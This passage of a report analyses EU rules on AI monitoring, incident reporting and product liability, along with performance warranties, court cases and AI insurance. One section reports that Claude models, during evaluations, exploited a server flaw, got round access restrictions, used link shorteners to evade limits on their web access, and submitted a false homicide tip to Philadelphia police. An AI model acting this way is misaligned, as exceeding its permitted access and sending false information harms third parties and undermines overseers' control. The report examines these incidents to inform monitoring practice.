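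Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider generally has to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A doctor's signature on a letter does not remove this duty, because indirect harm counts. For medical devices, most incidents fall under the reporting rules of EU device law, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

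Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the July 2026 amendments, as published in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, some go to the EU's AI Office instead, mainly those about systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

It is debatable whether these two articles have any effect yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I. The wording of the amendments supports this, because it postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter.

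But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until it applies, there is arguably no high-risk system to monitor. Article 111 supports this view, because its exemption for systems already on the market also covers a system released today. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The better reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 at the earliest. A medical device manufacturer would lose little by assuming that the two articles apply now, since EU device law already requires it to monitor its products.

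The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template. Providers of Annex III systems will have only three months between the new deadline and the start of their duties, and they need the plan to complete their technical documentation. They should settle what data their customers will send them without waiting for the guidance, because this may require changes to contracts.

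### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Monitoring also has to catch failures that nobody expected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

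On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

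Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later. Article 73 did not cover this incident. Even if it had, its 15-day limit would not have shortened the delay, because it starts only when the provider learns of an incident. A company that rarely searches its logs can meet this kind of deadline and still leave those affected uninformed for months.

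Finding incidents in transcripts is also difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the meantime, cutting off access offers firmer protection than the training change, because it works even if the model misbehaves and nobody notices.

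The police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without noticing it. Family doctors can similarly miss errors in the discharge tool's letters. A doctor who reads a plausible letter with one medicine missing has no reason to complain, so the hospital cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the letters are complete.

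## Paying when the system fails

If monitoring shows that the example discharge tool omits more medicines than its provider promised, the hospital has paid for a worse tool than agreed, and a patient may have been harmed. The contract usually determines what the hospital gets, but the patient never signed it and has to rely on liability law. Insurance can cover both losses, unless the policy excludes AI.

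### Building a performance warranty

A performance warranty is a contractual promise that a system will reach a stated level of performance, with a stated payment if it does not. It needs a measure of performance, a trigger for payment, a way to prove breach, a cap on the payment and a list of exclusions.

The best measure is one that both sides can count cheaply. For the illustrative tool, that is omitted medicines. A pharmacist has already confirmed each patient's list, so ordinary software can compare every draft with it, and people need to look only at the mismatches. At the promised limit of one omission per 1,000 drafts, the hospital's 73,000 drafts a year would include 73 with a medicine missing. (To keep the arithmetic simple, this warranty has one limit for all ages.)

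Payment could depend on the number of omissions or on the tool's underlying error rate. A count is simpler because nobody has to argue about confidence levels, but the provider may have to pay because of chance. If it pays whenever the count exceeds 73, a tool that exactly meets the limit will trigger a payment in nearly half of all years. A tool with a true rate of 0.75 per 1,000 would average about 55 omissions a year and trigger a payment in fewer than one year in 100. The provider therefore needs the tool's error rate to be well below the limit, as it did in testing.

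Suppose the annual fee is €200,000, and the provider refunds 1% of it for each omission above 73, up to half the fee. The €100,000 cap lets the provider budget for the worst case. But the refund reaches the cap at 123 omissions, and further ones cost the provider nothing, so the hospital also needs a right to cancel.

The hospital needs its own copy of the logs to prove a breach, and the contract should name someone to settle disputed cases. The exclusions might cover records with missing pages and settings that the hospital changed, and the provider should have to prove that an exclusion applies. An exclusion for "errors inherent in AI" would cancel the warranty. The hospital should also check whether the contract makes the refund its only remedy, because correcting thousands of letters could cost more than €100,000.

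Severe errors are too rare for this kind of refund, because their yearly count could easily double or halve by chance. A fixed payment for each confirmed severe error would work better.

### What AI suppliers' terms promise

The large model developers promise much less. Under its 2025 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI supplied the service "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's commercial terms made the customer responsible for judging whether an output suited its purpose, and generally limited liability to 12 months' fees. Suppliers revise such terms often, so a buyer should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

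Suppliers do make firm promises about things other than correct answers. OpenAI's business terms have included a warranty that the service will materially match its documentation, which helps a customer only as far as the documentation describes performance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over outputs. Microsoft has also promised 99.9% availability for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, with credits if it falls short. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, but availability doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

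Errors matter more when the AI system is an agent, because agents act on their own answers. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

A provider that builds on someone else's model may owe its customer more under one contract than it can recover from the model's developer under another. Suppose the provider in the example pays a model developer €15,000 a year, and an update to the model causes the extra omissions. The provider would owe the hospital up to €100,000. It could recover at most €15,000 from the developer, and only if it could show that the developer had broken a promise.

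### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, prevents suppliers from using such terms against an injured person. It makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were careful. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

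Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The developer of a defective model inside the product can be liable as well. A company that only uses bought software, such as a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), is not a manufacturer. But anyone who develops a product for their own use is, so a hospital that built its own discharge tool could be liable.

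Products already on the market stay under the older rules. In the preamble, however, the European Union treats a substantial modification as a new release, whether it results from an update or from an AI system's continued learning. A provider that replaces the language model in an old tool in 2027 may therefore bring that tool under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect or that the law requires. The European Union expressly distinguishes this from fitness for use, so a tool that writes clumsy but harmless letters is not defective. An unsafe tool can be defective even if it meets its specification. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse and any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning alone, such as "check all outputs" at the foot of the screen, cannot make an unsafe product safe.

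The Directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court could judge an AI tool in two ways. It could ask whether the tool as a whole is less safe than the public may expect, in which case one severe error in 10,000 drafts might be acceptable, at least if doctors do no better. Or it could treat the single dangerous letter as the failure, much as it would treat a glass bottle that explodes. The first reading fits the instruction to consider all circumstances. The second would come close to a duty of result for every letter. It gets some support from the preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

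A provider might also argue that a false sentence is information, which the European Union does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the patient has the better argument, because the discharge tool's software produces the wrong dose itself, while a newspaper only prints advice that a person wrote.

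### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a letter doubles the dose of a blood thinner, the family doctor prescribes that dose, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. Normally only the provider could explain what went wrong, so the Directive makes these things easier to prove in several ways.

If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court presumes a defect if the provider does not comply, if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could count as such requirements, but only once they start to apply in December 2027.

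Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. Bleeding is typical of too much blood thinner. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. The provider can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

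The provider could have to disclose its assurance case, including any doubts recorded there. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to record fewer doubts. That would be bad for safety. It would also be risky in court, because a provider with thin records will struggle to rebut a presumption against it.

The provider owes the patient the same amount even though the hospital doctor signed the letter without reading it, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the compensation. The patient's own fault can reduce it. National law determines whether the provider can then recover part of the money from the hospital.

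### Defences

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. For software, the Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and updates were within the manufacturer's control. A provider that can still send updates to its tool counts as having that control.

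Another defence applies if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider that followed a faulty one probably could not use this defence, just as the wind farm contractor could not rely on J101.

The "development risk" defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Since everyone in the field knows that language models invent facts, this defence looks weak when a model invents a dose. It might succeed for a wholly new kind of failure. Finland will not allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it for most products.

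### Losses and claimants left out

The Directive covers only damage suffered by human beings, although someone who takes over their rights, such as an insurer, can bring the claim. It therefore doesn't cover many typical AI failures.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
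| A company's corrupted customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| The hospital's cost of correcting letters | No |
| Money lost through an agent's bad trades | No, because it is purely economic loss |
| A job lost to a discriminatory screening tool | No |

People whose losses are not covered must use contract, negligence or discrimination law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This is a weak answer on compensation, because the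 AI Act gives injured people no right to it.

### National laws behind schedule

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Januschewsky reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia to those that have finished and lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished.

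An individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. In a country that is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person would therefore start from the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. According to Wolf Theiss, Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it late. Poland's draft leaves products sold before the new act takes effect under the old rules.

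National laws may still differ once they are enacted. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. The Directive does not expressly allow such variations, so the courts may have to rule on them.

### How courts have divided responsibility

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the discount after travelling, but a page on the airline's website said he could not. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, finding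 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it over another.

The tribunal based its ruling on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have had a better defence. The small-claims decision binds no other court, and whoever built the chatbot was not a party to the case. The EU's Directive would not have helped Moffatt, because his loss was purely economic.

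A warning can defeat a negligence claim if the user heeded it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the story was false, and did not publish it. Moffatt, by contrast, believed the chatbot and bought tickets.

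US courts have also begun to treat some AI services as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the app, but not over the ideas and expressions in it. The EU draws a similar distinction between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

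Suppliers may also be directly liable for their customers' decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that screening tools made by Workday, a software company, discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if it was in fact rejecting candidates for them. In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

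In August 2025 a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal 2019 crash between Tesla and a driver using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The driver had reached for his dropped phone and hit two people, killing one. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla owed its share of that, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

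Under the EU's Directive, if a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation, whatever its share of the blame. It could then have tried to recover the driver's share from him. A supplier that relies on human oversight therefore carries the risk that the human cannot pay their share.

### Insuring the guarantee

A provider can pass part of its risk to an insurer. Performance cover pays when a system performs below an agreed level. Munich Re has sold such cover for AI since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Liability cover instead pays third parties the system harms.

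Some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary liability policies, which many companies had assumed covered it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A provider that promises to compensate a hospital should check whether its own policy contains such an exclusion.

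To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often the system will fail, how much each failure will cost, and how many customers will be affected at once. Under the illustrative warranty, the insurer will pay almost nothing while the tool averages 55 omissions a year. If a bad model update doubles that rate, the refund averages about €73,000. With a 5% chance of such an update each year, the expected cost is about €3,650 per hospital. The present error rate hardly affects this figure, so the insurer mainly needs to know how often updates go wrong, which a test of the current version cannot show.

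For 100 such hospitals, the expected cost is €365,000 a year. If each hospital's tool failed independently, the insurer could plan for about five claims a year. But if all 100 use the same model, their tools fail together, so the insurer has no claims in 19 years out of 20 and owes about €7.3 million in the other year. It must either hold enough capital to cover that year and charge the hospitals for doing so, or refuse to insure so many hospitals that use the same model.

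Supporters of insurance argue that it makes AI safer. An insurer loses money when its customers' systems fail, so it has reason to inspect them and to charge careful providers less. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began combining boiler insurance with inspections in 1866. US car insurers fund the institute that compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can sometimes regulate behaviour better than governments, because they have better data and stronger incentives.

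Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers seldom do this. An insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising prices, capping payments or excluding a risk. It also gains little from costly safety research that its competitors can copy. Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. Josephine Wolff's 2022 history of that market describes insurers struggling to work out which security measures reduced losses.

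The 2026 exclusions support the sceptics, since an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it. The specialist insurers are more hopeful, but they sell the policies, and some also sell the assessments that customers need to get cover. Their case is strongest for failures that are frequent, easy to count and limited in cost, such as omitted medicines. An insurer with data from 100 hospitals might learn which updates cause those omissions. It would learn much less about a catastrophe that has never happened, and victims would bear most of that loss because the policy is capped.
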